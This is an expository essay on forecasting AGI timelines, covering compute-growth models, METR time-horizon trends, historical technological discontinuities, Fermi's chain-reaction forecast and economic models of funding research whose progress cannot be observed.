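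Suppose, as a simplification, that AGI needs a trillion times the effective compute available in 2020. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, developers reach that level in about 22 years, in 2042. If it grows 10.7-fold a year, they reach it in about 12 years, in 2032. Correcting only the estimate of algorithmic progress gives 2033. The real models are more complicated, but growth rates affect them similarly. Davidson's 2023 version, which added AI's contribution to its own development, had a median of 2043. Using the newer growth rates moved that median to 2030.

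Cotra based algorithmic progress mainly on one study of image recognition, where the compute needed to match a 2012 system halved about every 16 months. Cotra then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers could not measure and optimise it directly. But the image task was already easy, and later work found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks, where more remains to discover. Even the corrected rate may be too low, because it relies on outside estimates of developers' compute use, and Kaplan's disclosure suggests that many of those were too high. If so, better algorithms must account for more of the improvement.

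Cotra had described algorithmic progress as the least researched part of the model, but the forecast still gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median of a typical forecast today. This may be partly because it used single values instead of ranges for important growth rates. If growth each year is three times what was expected, the error compounds to a factor of about 50,000 over a decade.

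The retrospective considers Yudkowsky's objection and finds no change of paradigm so far. It identifies one bend in the trend, around 2024, when developers began giving models more compute to work on each answer, but judges it too small to have upset the forecast. It credits Yudkowsky for a different argument. If deep learning were not going to succeed until the 2050s, researchers would probably find something else first, so Cotra's date was likely to be too late either way.

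This verdict is provisional because nobody has built AGI, so the retrospective could check Cotra's growth rates but not the anchors. The corrected model's date of 2030 now matches current opinion, but that opinion could also be wrong.

### Extending a visible trend

Some forecasters prefer to extrapolate from what AI systems can already do. The best-known measure is METR's *time horizon*, described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It rates a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, where length is the time a human expert would take. METR tests a model on tasks of many lengths, mostly in software, and fits a curve to its success rate. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time.

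METR (2026) reports that the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it now doubles every 3.6 months, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If the current pace continues, the horizon will reach a full year of work, about 2,000 hours, in 20 months. At the older pace, it would take more than three years.

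Such a forecast needs both the current horizon and its rate of growth. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too high or too low. At the latest pace of growth, an error of that size would shift a forecast by only about four months. It would be a larger problem if METR had recruited stronger people for its harder tasks, because this could change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler could not test whether this had happened.

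A steady doubling time also does not mean steady progress in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the difficulty of 228 tasks from the results of 26 AI systems. Among tasks of about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for the systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lewis raised this problem of unequal units about all measures of AI ability.

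Long tasks are also the hardest to calibrate. In METR's January 2026 version of the test, only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours had measured human times, and the rest had estimates. By May, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR added longer tasks in November, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure.

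### Abilities that have no trend yet

METR's trend comes mainly from tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR (2026) found similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer through its screen. If both horizons doubled every seven months, screen-based tasks would lag by three to four years. This lag can be calculated only because models can already do some screen-based tasks; when no model shows an ability, there is no horizon to extrapolate.

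The average can hide such abilities even within software. METR tested an agent based on GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them and always failed on another third. The trend in the average does not show when later agents will be able to do the tasks this one always failed.

METR's November tests included work that requires judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to work like this, where success is hard to define or slow to confirm. Like other scores of zero, the count of useful evaluations does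 not show how close the models came.

Forecasters have mostly relied on judgement where these trends are missing. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, which accompanied the scenario *AI 2027*, estimated when AI would do all the coding that an AI company's best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply. They started from a benchmark of research tasks and listed what a system that had mastered it would still lack. They had data on handling longer tasks and lowering costs, but most of their other estimates were much less rigorous.

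One missing ability was working without feedback from ready-made tests. Jurkovic estimated that developing it would take three months, Lifland six, and a group of professional forecasters 18. Lifland's 80% interval ran from less than one month to almost four years. Lifland also added 5.5 months for unforeseen obstacles. Forecasting this way means assuming that the same sort of progress that produced the visible abilities will produce each missing one, in months or years instead of decades.

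Their simpler method extended METR's trend from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in early 2025, with a doubling time of 4.5 months. The result depended on the horizon required for full automation and on whether the doubling time would change. Jurkovic's median estimate of the required horizon was about six weeks of work, and Lifland's was ten years. The table shows how long the trend takes to reach the required horizon, before any adjustment for cost or for AI speeding up its own development.

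| Each doubling takes | To six weeks of work | To ten years of work |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the one before | 2.4 years | 3.1 years |
| The same time | 3.7 years | 6.1 years |
| 10% more time than the one before | 5.9 years | 14 years |

If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, so even requiring an extremely long horizon adds little delay. Lifland gave this case and a constant doubling time a probability of 45% each. Choosing between them was largely a judgement about tasks far longer than any in the data.

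### How the AI Futures models changed

In December 2025, Lifland and other forecasters at the AI Futures Project replaced this model with the *AI Futures Model* (2025). It put full automation of coding three to five years later, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less in the meantime. The new milestone was an *Automated Coder*, an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

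These dates still depended heavily on the future shape of the time-horizon trend. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that changing one of the model's 33 parameters, which controls whether doublings get easier, could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative has eight parameters, which makes it easier to examine, but evidence about very long tasks is still missing.

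In August 2026 the AI Futures Project replaced the time horizon with *coding uplift* as its preferred measure, acknowledging that nobody knew which horizon, if any, would correspond to an Automated Coder. Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no benefit, so the forecasters extrapolate the uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. The uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, giving a forecast of spring 2028.

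The starting point is uncertain too. Kokotajlo treats an uplift of 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value, based on a METR study that probably underestimated the benefit. Starting from 1.04, the same calculation gives 44 months. In Anthropic's internal surveys, employees' estimates of the uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, but the forecasters think employees probably overestimate it.

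A steady rise in uplift can also hide a remaining obstacle. Suppose people must still do 10% of the work at their old speed. Uplift could then never exceed 10, even if AI did the rest instantly, but it could still double from 2 to 4 without any sign of the limit. The full model assumes there is no permanent limit, because the forecasters consider it unrealistic that people will always be better at some important coding tasks. They may well be right, but past growth in uplift cannot confirm this.

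The project also made a forecast from the revenue of the leading AI company, and all three measures gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo found somewhat reassuring. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from three independent forecasts, because the same people chose the parameters and each forecast relies on the same model of how effective compute will grow. The forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing the parameters, but acknowledge that they may have been biased towards their existing views.

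They also adjusted the results by hand for what the model leaves out, such as shortages of training data or AI systems too unreliable to trust with the work. One forecaster lowered their modeled chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. All of these forecasts assume that development goes as fast as technically possible, so a deliberate slowdown would make the real date later.

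### Why a steady pace may reveal little about the next step

Both the sum of missing abilities and the time-horizon trend encourage forecasters to judge the next step by the last few. A result from the study of evolution shows when this fails. The physicist Brandon Carter developed it in the 1980s to study how unlikely intelligent life was, and the economist Robin Hanson later extended it.

Suppose a thief has one hour to open three locks in order, dialling at random without recording which combinations have been tried. The locks take an average of 10, 100 and 1,000 hours to open, so the chance of opening all three in time is about one in six million. Thieves who succeed spend about 15 minutes on each lock on average, even though the third is 100 times as hard as the first, and have about 15 minutes left over.

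The reason is that an hour is very short compared with the time any of these locks normally takes. The chance of opening a given lock is therefore almost the same in every minute of the hour, and every way of dividing the hour between the locks is about equally likely. In general, if *n* hard steps have average times *m*₁ to *m*ₙ, the chance of completing them all within a much shorter time *T* is approximately

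(*T*/*m*₁) × (*T*/*m*₂) × … × (*T*/*m*ₙ) ÷ *n*!

Harder steps make success rarer, but when success occurs, each hard step takes *T*/(*n* + 1) on average, however hard it is. Easy steps still take their usual short time.

Now suppose that a successful thief finds a fourth lock, which takes 10,000 hours to open on average. The chance of opening it in the 15 minutes left is 1 in 40,000, far lower than opening three locks in 45 minutes might suggest.

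This weakens the evolution anchor in particular. People can only study the history of a planet where intelligence evolved, so they would see a fairly regular series of steps even if intelligence almost never evolved on similar planets. The time evolution took on Earth therefore doesn't show how much compute a typical rerun would need.

The result applies less directly to AI research, because researchers would still be here to record it if progress had stopped. A steady series of advances in a field chosen beforehand is evidence that the steps were not extremely hard. But a forecaster who looks back over many lines of research and picks the most advanced one has selected for luck. Even where past steps were easy, the next one may be of a different kind. Judgement may be such a step for models trained on tasks with checkable answers.

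Davidson tested how much a forecast based only on past failure would change if AGI required a series of steps. With several steps to complete, the yearly chance of AGI starts very low, rises to a peak and then slowly declines. After a few decades, it is within a factor of two of the chance in the model without these steps. The two are close because neither uses information about how many steps remain, so the forecaster can't rule out that only one is left.

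## How sudden past advances were, and who saw them coming

Forecasters can check how often other technologies have advanced suddenly, and whether anyone expected it, even without knowing how many steps remain before AGI. The research group AI Impacts collected such cases in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which it updated until 2020.

### Measuring a jump in years

The researchers searched for advances reputed to be sudden, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin, and asked other people for suggestions. For each one, they looked for historical data on measures such as the weight of cotton one person could clean in a day. This gave them 38 trends in about 21 areas.

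AI Impacts measured a jump by how many years early it came, compared with the earlier trend. Suppose a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by 2 units a year. Five years later, an invention raises it to 800. At the old rate, that gain would have taken 100 years, so it came 95 years early. AI Impacts called a jump large if it came at least 100 years early, and robust if, in its judgement, the jump clearly departed from the earlier trend.

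The 38 trends contained 88 jumps of at least ten years, but only 14 of these were both large and robust. They came from ten events:

| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | Height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern* | Ship size | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
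| Second transatlantic telegraph | The same | 1,335 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of carrying weapons across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | Explosive energy per unit of weight | about 7,000 |
| Paris Gun | Height reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First intercontinental missile | Speed of carrying weapons across the Atlantic | about 500 |
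| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | Warmest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

The size of a jump depends on the measure and on the trend that people expected. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, notes that the *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. That put it 400 years ahead of a steady exponential trend, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of the steepening curve that British warship sizes had followed. Nuclear weapons were not clearly a cheaper way to cause an explosion, and penicillin caused no jump in American deaths from syphilis.

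### What people could have noticed beforehand

Several of these jumps followed visible progress on another measure. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909. If it had had enough range to cross the Atlantic in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But aeroplanes got faster for 16 years before one could cross. When one did, in 1919, it was about four times as fast as the best liner, so the record for crossing the Atlantic jumped.

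The intercontinental missile is a similar case. A ballistic missile has no power for most of its flight, so it needs a speed of about 7,000 knots to cross even the narrowest part of the Atlantic. The fastest aircraft in AI Impacts' record of crossings had reached 288 knots, so any missile that could cross at all would beat the record by a factor of more than 20. Rockets had been improving faster than aircraft, and Grace argues that someone watching both trends could plausibly have predicted the jump. But Grace was writing in hindsight, knowing which of many trends had mattered.

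The jump in the temperatures at which materials superconduct came after only a short warning. Physicists had understood their theory to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found an unexpected kind of material that superconducted at roughly that temperature, which was surprising given the theory but not far above the trend. A related material passed 90 kelvin the next year. There may have been no technical warning at all of the Paris Gun, which Germany used to shell Paris in the First World War. Grace suggests that such a gun had been feasible for some time but nobody had wanted one.

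A jump can also signal a change in the rate of progress. The rate changed sharply in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of those at least one sharp change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking.

Jumps were most common in features of products, such as the size of ships. These 16 trends averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. This fits Christiano's expectation that progress is smoother on whatever people are trying hardest to improve, but Grace did not test the effect of effort directly. Neither of the two AI trends, in chess and image recognition, had a jump of ten years. The image recognition data covered only two years before the system under study, so it could hardly show what normal progress looked like.

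### How often technologies jump

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large, robust jump. AI Impacts picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so it treats 32% as only a loose upper limit for similar technologies. The average rate was about 0.1% per trend per year, or 1% per decade. Grace concluded that large jumps were not very common, but more common than AI Impacts had thought.

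A forum post, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, tried to avoid this selection by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list that wasn't compiled to find jumps. Its author counted 12 big jumps, or 24%. That is lower than AI Impacts' 32%, but AI Impacts studied suspected cases, where jumps should be more common than among ordinary technologies. The post's author judged most technologies by reading their Wikipedia entries, and warned that an interest in sudden advances might have inflated the count.

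The author guessed that a third of the 12 would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, or four of the 50 technologies (8%). A member of AI Impacts replied that the group had already studied seven of the technologies that the post rated as big jumps, and had found large, robust jumps in three. At that rate, about five of the 12 would qualify, or 10% of the 50, though seven cases are too few to tell which estimate is better.

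The 24% figure covers a technology's whole history, so the chance of a jump just as AI reaches human level is lower. Where the post found a big jump, it came an average of 88 years after the technology began or after 1750, whichever was later. If the chance is spread evenly over time, a technology that jumps has about an 11% chance of doing so in any given decade. Multiplying by the 24% chance that it jumps at all gives less than 3% per decade. The author gave higher odds for AI, with a 30% chance that it would ever have a large, robust jump and, if it did, a 2% chance per year, but based these on forecasting experience and not on a calculation.

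### Whether AGI would be an exception

A low rate for technology in general would matter less if AGI were unusual. In AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018), the group lists reasons to expect a jump and answers each one. Besides the comparison with chimpanzees that Christiano and Yudkowsky debated, the list includes these:

| Reason to expect a jump | AI Impacts' answer |
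|---|---|
| Intelligence may depend on one simple algorithm that nobody has found yet | People have discovered many simple things, and jumps were still rare |
| AI will help to improve AI, so each advance will speed up the next | Such feedback is common but rarely becomes fast enough to dominate |
| A developer can make many copies as soon as one system works | The copies replace slightly worse software, unless the first system was already a jump |
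| Larger brains seem to bring outsized gains, so more hardware may too | If hardware paid off so well, developers would already be using huge amounts of it |
| The first AGI may start at a high level on some entirely new measure | An important new ability would also cause a jump in some older, broader measure, such as profit |
| A system must match people at every necessary skill before it can replace them, and by then it will far exceed them at some | People can use a partial system alongside their own skills, and other technologies would show the same effect |

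AI Impacts found none of these reasons convincing but considered the question open. Several of its answers rely on large jumps being rare, and when it wrote those answers it had verified only about five such jumps. The later count of ten and Grace's change of mind weaken those answers somewhat.

The aeroplane and the missile also change how the last row of the table reads, because they show that the effect does sometimes occur in other technologies. Each had to reach a minimum range before it could compete, and by then it was far faster than its rivals. Whether the effect would occur in AI depends largely on how useful AI is before it can do a whole job. A program that writes half of the code saves a programmer work, whereas an aeroplane that can fly only halfway across the Atlantic is no help to a passenger.

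### Experts who expected a long wait

People close to an advance can also fail to see it coming. Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, gives the example of Wilbur Wright, who told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one.

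Yudkowsky's explanation is that when experts predict an advance is far off, they often mean only that they can't see how to achieve it, which feels the same whether success is fifty years away or two. Experts also tend to judge how far off an advance is by how hard the work is with their current tools, although in machine learning a student can often do in a week what was barely possible for anyone five years earlier.

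At a conference, Yudkowsky asked a panel of well-known AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One named a robot that could empty a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other said no program would score 80% to 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can work out what a pronoun refers to. A recent result had been 50% to 60%, and within months a program reached about 70%. That was still below the forecast's threshold, but the gap had narrowed much faster than the researcher's confidence suggested.

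Wording can change expert forecasts by decades. In a survey of 352 machine-learning researchers, one group gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people within 44 years. Others were asked about every *occupation* instead, and gave a 50% chance within 121 years.

In *Failures in technology forecasting*, Aird (2020) questioned the historical examples of failed forecasts. If Fermi gave a chain reaction a 10% chance, he may have been well calibrated, since events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. To find out, we would need a fair sample of his forecasts, but people remember this one because it went wrong. They are much less likely to remember experts who said "fifty years" and were right. Testing a progress measure only on successful training runs has the same problem.

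A comment on *Failures in technology forecasting* objected that it hardly matters whether Fermi said 10% or 0.001%, because he still lacked most of the information he needed to tell whether a chain reaction was possible. A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still give no useful warning, for instance by saying 10% every year until the event happens.

### Evidence that everybody accepts

Yudkowsky's title refers to a 1968 psychology experiment in which smoke filled a room while students filled out a questionnaire. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky thinks people were afraid of looking foolish, and that a fire alarm helps mainly by letting everyone know it is acceptable to leave.

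The essay allows that there will be evidence before AGI, but Yudkowsky compares it to smoke under a door, which people can always explain away. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, many concluded that chess needed less intelligence than they had thought. Yudkowsky took AlphaGo more seriously because its methods were more general, but he did not know whether a win at Go reliably comes ten years before AGI, since nobody has observed many civilisations develop AI and counted how often it does.

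Grace (2021) replied in *Beyond fire alarms* that even real fire alarms don't work this way. People often ignore them, and in a filmed repeat of the experiment a group stayed in the room while one was ringing. Grace agreed that fear of embarrassment makes people too relaxed about risks, but thought that concern usually grows gradually as evidence accumulates and a few people speak out early. For example, governments began to ban ozone-damaging chemicals after a 1976 scientific report, which followed years of work by people who were already worried. Biologists also raised concerns about combining DNA from different species while many colleagues still disagreed.

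Yudkowsky expects people to be about as uncertain just before AGI as they were in 2017, while Grace expects the evidence and the discussion to keep changing. They disagree partly about intermediate signals and partly about how people respond to them. The history of technology is relevant to the first disagreement, but a good progress measure would not settle the second, because people could still argue about what the measure meant.

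Grace also pointed out that people build fire alarms. An institution chooses a smoke level in advance and tells everyone to leave if it is reached. It could likewise choose an AI test result in advance and decide what to do if a system reaches it. This would spare people some of the embarrassment of looking frightened, but someone would still have to choose a result that comes early enough and does not cause too many false alarms.

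### A chain reaction that physicists could see coming

In 1939 Fermi doubted that a chain reaction was possible. By late 1942 he could predict almost exactly when one would begin.

The reactor Yudkowsky mentioned in the debate with Christiano was a pile of graphite and uranium that physicists built in layers at the University of Chicago. Uranium emits a few neutrons on its own, and the pile multiplied them more as it grew. The reaction would sustain itself once each generation of neutrons was at least as large as the one before.

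Fermi's *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (1952) describes how the team followed the pile's progress. Every night they put a piece of indium foil near its centre, and in the morning they measured how radioactive the neutrons had made it. The count rose slowly at first and then extremely fast, so it was hard to extrapolate. Fermi instead divided the square of the pile's effective radius, *R*², by the count, *A*. This ratio fell steadily as the pile grew, because the material was better than the minimum needed to sustain a reaction in an infinitely large pile. With material exactly at that minimum, the ratio would have stayed constant. It would reach zero at the size where the count became infinite and the reaction sustained itself.

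The last column of this table shows a simple forecast that extends a straight line through that row and the one above it.

| Layers built | Count per minute | *R*²/*A* | Layer at which the line reaches zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 | – |
| 25 | 148 | 270 | 48 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 | 50 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 | 53 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 | 54 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 | 56 |

The pile became able to sustain a reaction at about layer 56. Even at layer 25, the straight-line forecast was only eight layers too early. Fermi drew a curve instead, and according to Atomic Archive's *Computations Forecast Success*, he predicted the point days ahead, "almost to the exact brick". The team added layer 57 and started the reactor on 2 December 1942.

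Calculations made without these measurements were less precise. The Smyth Report, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, notes that the pile worked at three quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates called for.

The method worked because physicists knew from theory what to measure and what value it would have at the moment of success. They had also built and tested thirty smaller piles, according to an account by Fermi at the Nuclear Museum. Someone who knew that *R*²/*A* was falling, but not that success would come at zero, could have seen the progress but not predicted the date. AGI forecasters are at best in that position, because they have several measures that improve steadily but no theory that gives the value at which AGI appears.

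The team was also answering an easier question than the one Fermi faced in 1939. When they counted neutrons in the full pile, they already knew from earlier experiments that the material was good enough, and only had to find out how much of it they needed.

### Recent surprises in AI

Forecasters had no such measurement for mathematics. Superforecasters, who have unusually accurate records on other questions, gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It did so in July 2025. The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, a 50% forecast scores 0.25, and the worst possible forecast scores 1. This one scored about 0.95.

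Aird's point about Fermi applies here too. When well-calibrated forecasters give events a 2.3% chance, about one in 43 of those events should happen. But the result favours people who gave AI a better chance. Anyone who said 20% put almost nine times as much probability on what happened.

A sudden change can also come between one model and the next. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported results on its hardest simulated company network, which tests whether an AI model can carry out a complete cyberattack. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded, but its later GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run.

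Counting the steps completed in each attack would show better than a score of zero how close Sol came. Suppose an attack needs 20 steps in a row and ends at the first failure, with the same chance of success at every step:

| Chance of success at each step | Average steps completed | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 1% |
| 90% | 7.9 | 12% |
| 95% | 12.2 | 36% |
| 99% | 18.0 | 82% |

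As the chance of completing each step rises from 80% to 90%, the average number of steps completed doubles, while almost nine in ten attacks still fail. The step count therefore rises well before most attacks succeed. But it would be a poor guide if one step were much harder than the rest. A model stuck at step 12 would keep scoring about 12 however much it improved on the other steps, and could then suddenly finish the attack once it got past that step.

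The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how many they complete to an acceptable standard. The best score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 41.3% in November 2026. This rise was very fast, but the few early successes had already shown that some of the work was possible.

Scores on the index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months, which is about four doublings, or one every three months or so. Nobody could have calculated that rate from the first score alone, and extending it now would predict a score above 100% within about six months. The index also gives no partial credit, so a set of useless files counts the same as work that needs an hour of correction.

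### Who is surprised

Whether an advance looks sudden also depends on who is watching. The physicists in Chicago saw the reactor get closer to working with each layer they added. The American government was confident enough to arrange a $350 million plant based on the design before the reactor had worked. Most of the world learned about the project in August 1945, when the United States bombed Hiroshima, more than two and a half years after the first reaction. Yudkowsky argues that advances depend on what the best-informed people know, so outsiders can't infer much about the date from how hard the problem seems to them. He thinks it quite possible that people outside a secret AGI project will see few signs of AGI before the project succeeds.

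In the comments on *A prior for technological discontinuities*, one reader doubted that a smooth graph means much if only a few specialists see it. Ships grew larger over centuries, but the reader asked whether that progress was continuous for the Aztecs. The author replied that some of the advances on the list were sudden even for well-informed rivals. German submarines became much less effective after the Allies began using radar, although radar itself had gone through several gradual improvements.

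AI developers can test a model during training, and may hold stronger models they have not released. If a developer makes ten models, each slightly better than the last, and releases only the first and the tenth, outsiders see one large jump. We can't tell from the results for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra whether OpenAI saw a jump too, because there may have been versions in between. Giving outside testers earlier access would reduce this kind of surprise, since they could test the intermediate versions.

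Access does not help when the developers are surprised too. Wilbur Wright knew as much about flying machines as almost anyone alive in 1901, and Fermi was a leading nuclear physicist in 1939, yet later advances surprised both. Fermi's forecasts improved when he had something to measure.

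## Economic models of funding work whose progress cannot be seen

A research funder often has no measure of progress like Fermi's neutron counts. After four years without success, an approach may be one year from working or may never work, and the funder must decide whether to pay for a fifth. Economists have worked out when the funder should stop, and how to pay researchers who know more about their progress than the funder does.

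### The basic stopping rule

Suppose an approach has a probability *p* of being workable. If it is workable, success arrives at a constant hazard rate *r*; otherwise it never arrives. Funding costs *c* a year, and a success is worth *V* to the funder.

A workable approach goes *t* years without success with probability *e*⁻ʳᵗ, while an unworkable one always does. The odds that the approach is workable therefore fall by this factor:

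odds after *t* silent years = *p*/(1 − *p*) × *e*⁻ʳᵗ

If the current probability is *P*, the chance of success per year is *Pr*, so funding brings an expected benefit of *PrV* a year. The funder should stop when this falls to the yearly cost *c*, at *P* = *c*/(*rV*). Waiting for *P* to rise doesn't help, because more time without success can only lower it further.

For example, let *p* = 0.5, *r* = 0.2 and *V* = 20*c*. The threshold is then 1/(0.2 × 20) = 0.25. The odds have to fall from 1 to 1/3 to reach it, which takes ln 3 ÷ 0.2, or about 5.5 years. A funder who follows this rule succeeds a third of the time, and a quarter of the approaches it abandons would eventually have worked. Continuing would rescue some of these, but on average it would cost more than the successes are worth.

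### A hidden first stage

Many projects need two breakthroughs in sequence, and the funder may see only the second. Suppose each one arrives at a rate *s* once work on it begins. For a workable project, the hazard rate of completion after *t* silent years is

*s*²*t*/(1 + *st*)

This rate starts at zero, because nobody can complete the second stage before the first, and rises towards *s*. The odds that the project is workable are now multiplied by *e*⁻ˢᵗ(1 + *st*), which changes very little at first.

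In the table, *s* is 0.4, so a workable project takes five years on average, as in the one-stage example. The other numbers are the same as before, and the benefits are in multiples of the yearly cost.

| Silent years | One stage: chance it is workable | One stage: benefit per year | Two stages: chance it is workable | Two stages: benefit per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.0 | 50% | 0 |
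| 1 | 45% | 1.8 | 48% | 1.1 |
| 3 | 35% | 1.4 | 40% | 1.7 |
| 5.5 | 25% | 1.0 | 26% | 1.4 |
| 7.5 | 18% | 0.7 | 17% | 1.0 |

A funder who treats the two-stage project as a one-stage project stops after 5.5 years, when the expected benefit of further funding is still 1.4 times its cost. The best time to stop is about 7.5 years. By then the project has only a 17% chance of being workable, but if it is workable, there is a 75% chance that the researchers have already finished the first stage. The funder also has to accept an expected loss for about the first ten months, when the expected benefit is below the cost.

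If the funder could see the first breakthrough, it could stop after about 4.5 years without one, and otherwise continue until the project succeeded. This would almost double the project's expected net value, from 2.1 to 4.0 times the yearly cost. In *Setting Interim Deadlines to Persuade* (2022), a fully informed funder follows a similar plan for a two-stage project with a final deadline, stopping at an earlier date if the first stage is still incomplete.

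### Researchers who can divert the money

These calculations assume that researchers spend the money on the project. Bergemann and Hege (2001), in *The Financing of Innovation*, studied an entrepreneur who can keep the money instead. The project may not be workable, and the entrepreneur asks an investor for more money in each period.

In this model, funding stops too early. The expected benefit has to repay the investor and also give the entrepreneur at least as much as keeping the money would. The entrepreneur gets the full value of any diverted money, so the benefit must be at least twice the cost. Funding therefore ends, at the latest, when the probability falls to 2*c*/(*rV*), twice the efficient threshold. In the one-stage example that limit is 0.5, so the project would get no funding. An approach that started with a probability of 0.8 would get at most 6.9 years of funding instead of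 12.4.

An entrepreneur who keeps the money instead of spending it on the project learns nothing bad about the project, so it still looks worth funding in the next period. If the investor can see how the money was used, the entrepreneur can repeat this argument every period, and the investor has to release money more and more slowly to make delay less attractive. An investor who cannot see this takes the lack of success as evidence against the project and eventually stops funding it. Bergemann and Hege conclude that the project is worth more when the investor cannot see how the entrepreneur uses the money. This result depends on the investor being unable to commit in advance to a stopping date.

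### Asking researchers about their progress

Green and Taylor (2016), in *Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress*, studied a two-stage project in which only the researcher sees the first breakthrough. The researcher can divert money and lie about progress. Everyone knows that the project is workable, so the funder would never stop funding an honest researcher, and deadlines serve only to keep the researcher working.

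A single final deadline is a poor way to keep a researcher from diverting the money. Suppose a project needs two breakthroughs, each arriving at a rate of 0.4 a year, and three months remain. A researcher who needs one more has about a 10% chance of finishing, but one who still needs both has a 0.5% chance and will probably do better by diverting the money. A strict deadline for the first breakthrough doesn't work either, because the funder can't see progress and a researcher who missed the deadline would claim to have met it.

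The best contract in the model has a *soft deadline*, before which the researcher doesn't have to report anything. A researcher who then reports the first breakthrough gets a fixed and fairly short time to finish. Otherwise, the researcher goes on probation, during which the funder may end the project at any moment, at a constant hazard rate. A researcher who reports a breakthrough during probation gets the same fixed time to finish.

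Using the numbers from the two-stage example, and assuming diverted money is worth its full value to the researcher, Green and Taylor's formulas give a soft deadline of 3.7 years. A researcher who reports progress gets another 3.4 years, and the hazard rate of termination during probation is 0.29 a year. A researcher with no breakthrough gains nothing by lying, because a false report only sets a final deadline that the researcher will probably miss. One who has made the breakthrough prefers that deadline to the risk of sudden termination.

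Green and Taylor also found that a small reporting burden, such as paperwork, can help the funder by making false reports less attractive. The funder does better when the researcher can see the first breakthrough than when nobody can.

The contract works only if the funder will actually cancel projects at random. In a related model by Feng, Westerfield and colleagues, where projects can suffer setbacks, a sponsor who cannot commit to random cancellation gives the contractor more time instead.

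Self-reports are less useful in a model where the project may be bad. In *Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings* (Li 2026), a researcher may privately find proof that the project is good. The funder could then offer a smaller bonus for success, since the researcher knows that success is more likely, but this would give the researcher a reason to hide the finding. One of Li's optimal contracts therefore does not use reports, and its bonus for success depends only on the date. The bonus rises during a research stage and then drops to a level at which only a researcher with a finding keeps working.

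The two models lead to different conclusions about reports partly because the hidden events differ. Green and Taylor's first breakthrough is a necessary part of the project, and a researcher who has made it needs time to finish, whereas Li's finding is only information. More informative research can leave both sides worse off in Li's model, because a researcher who works and finds nothing becomes pessimistic sooner and is then harder to motivate.

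### Tolerating early failure

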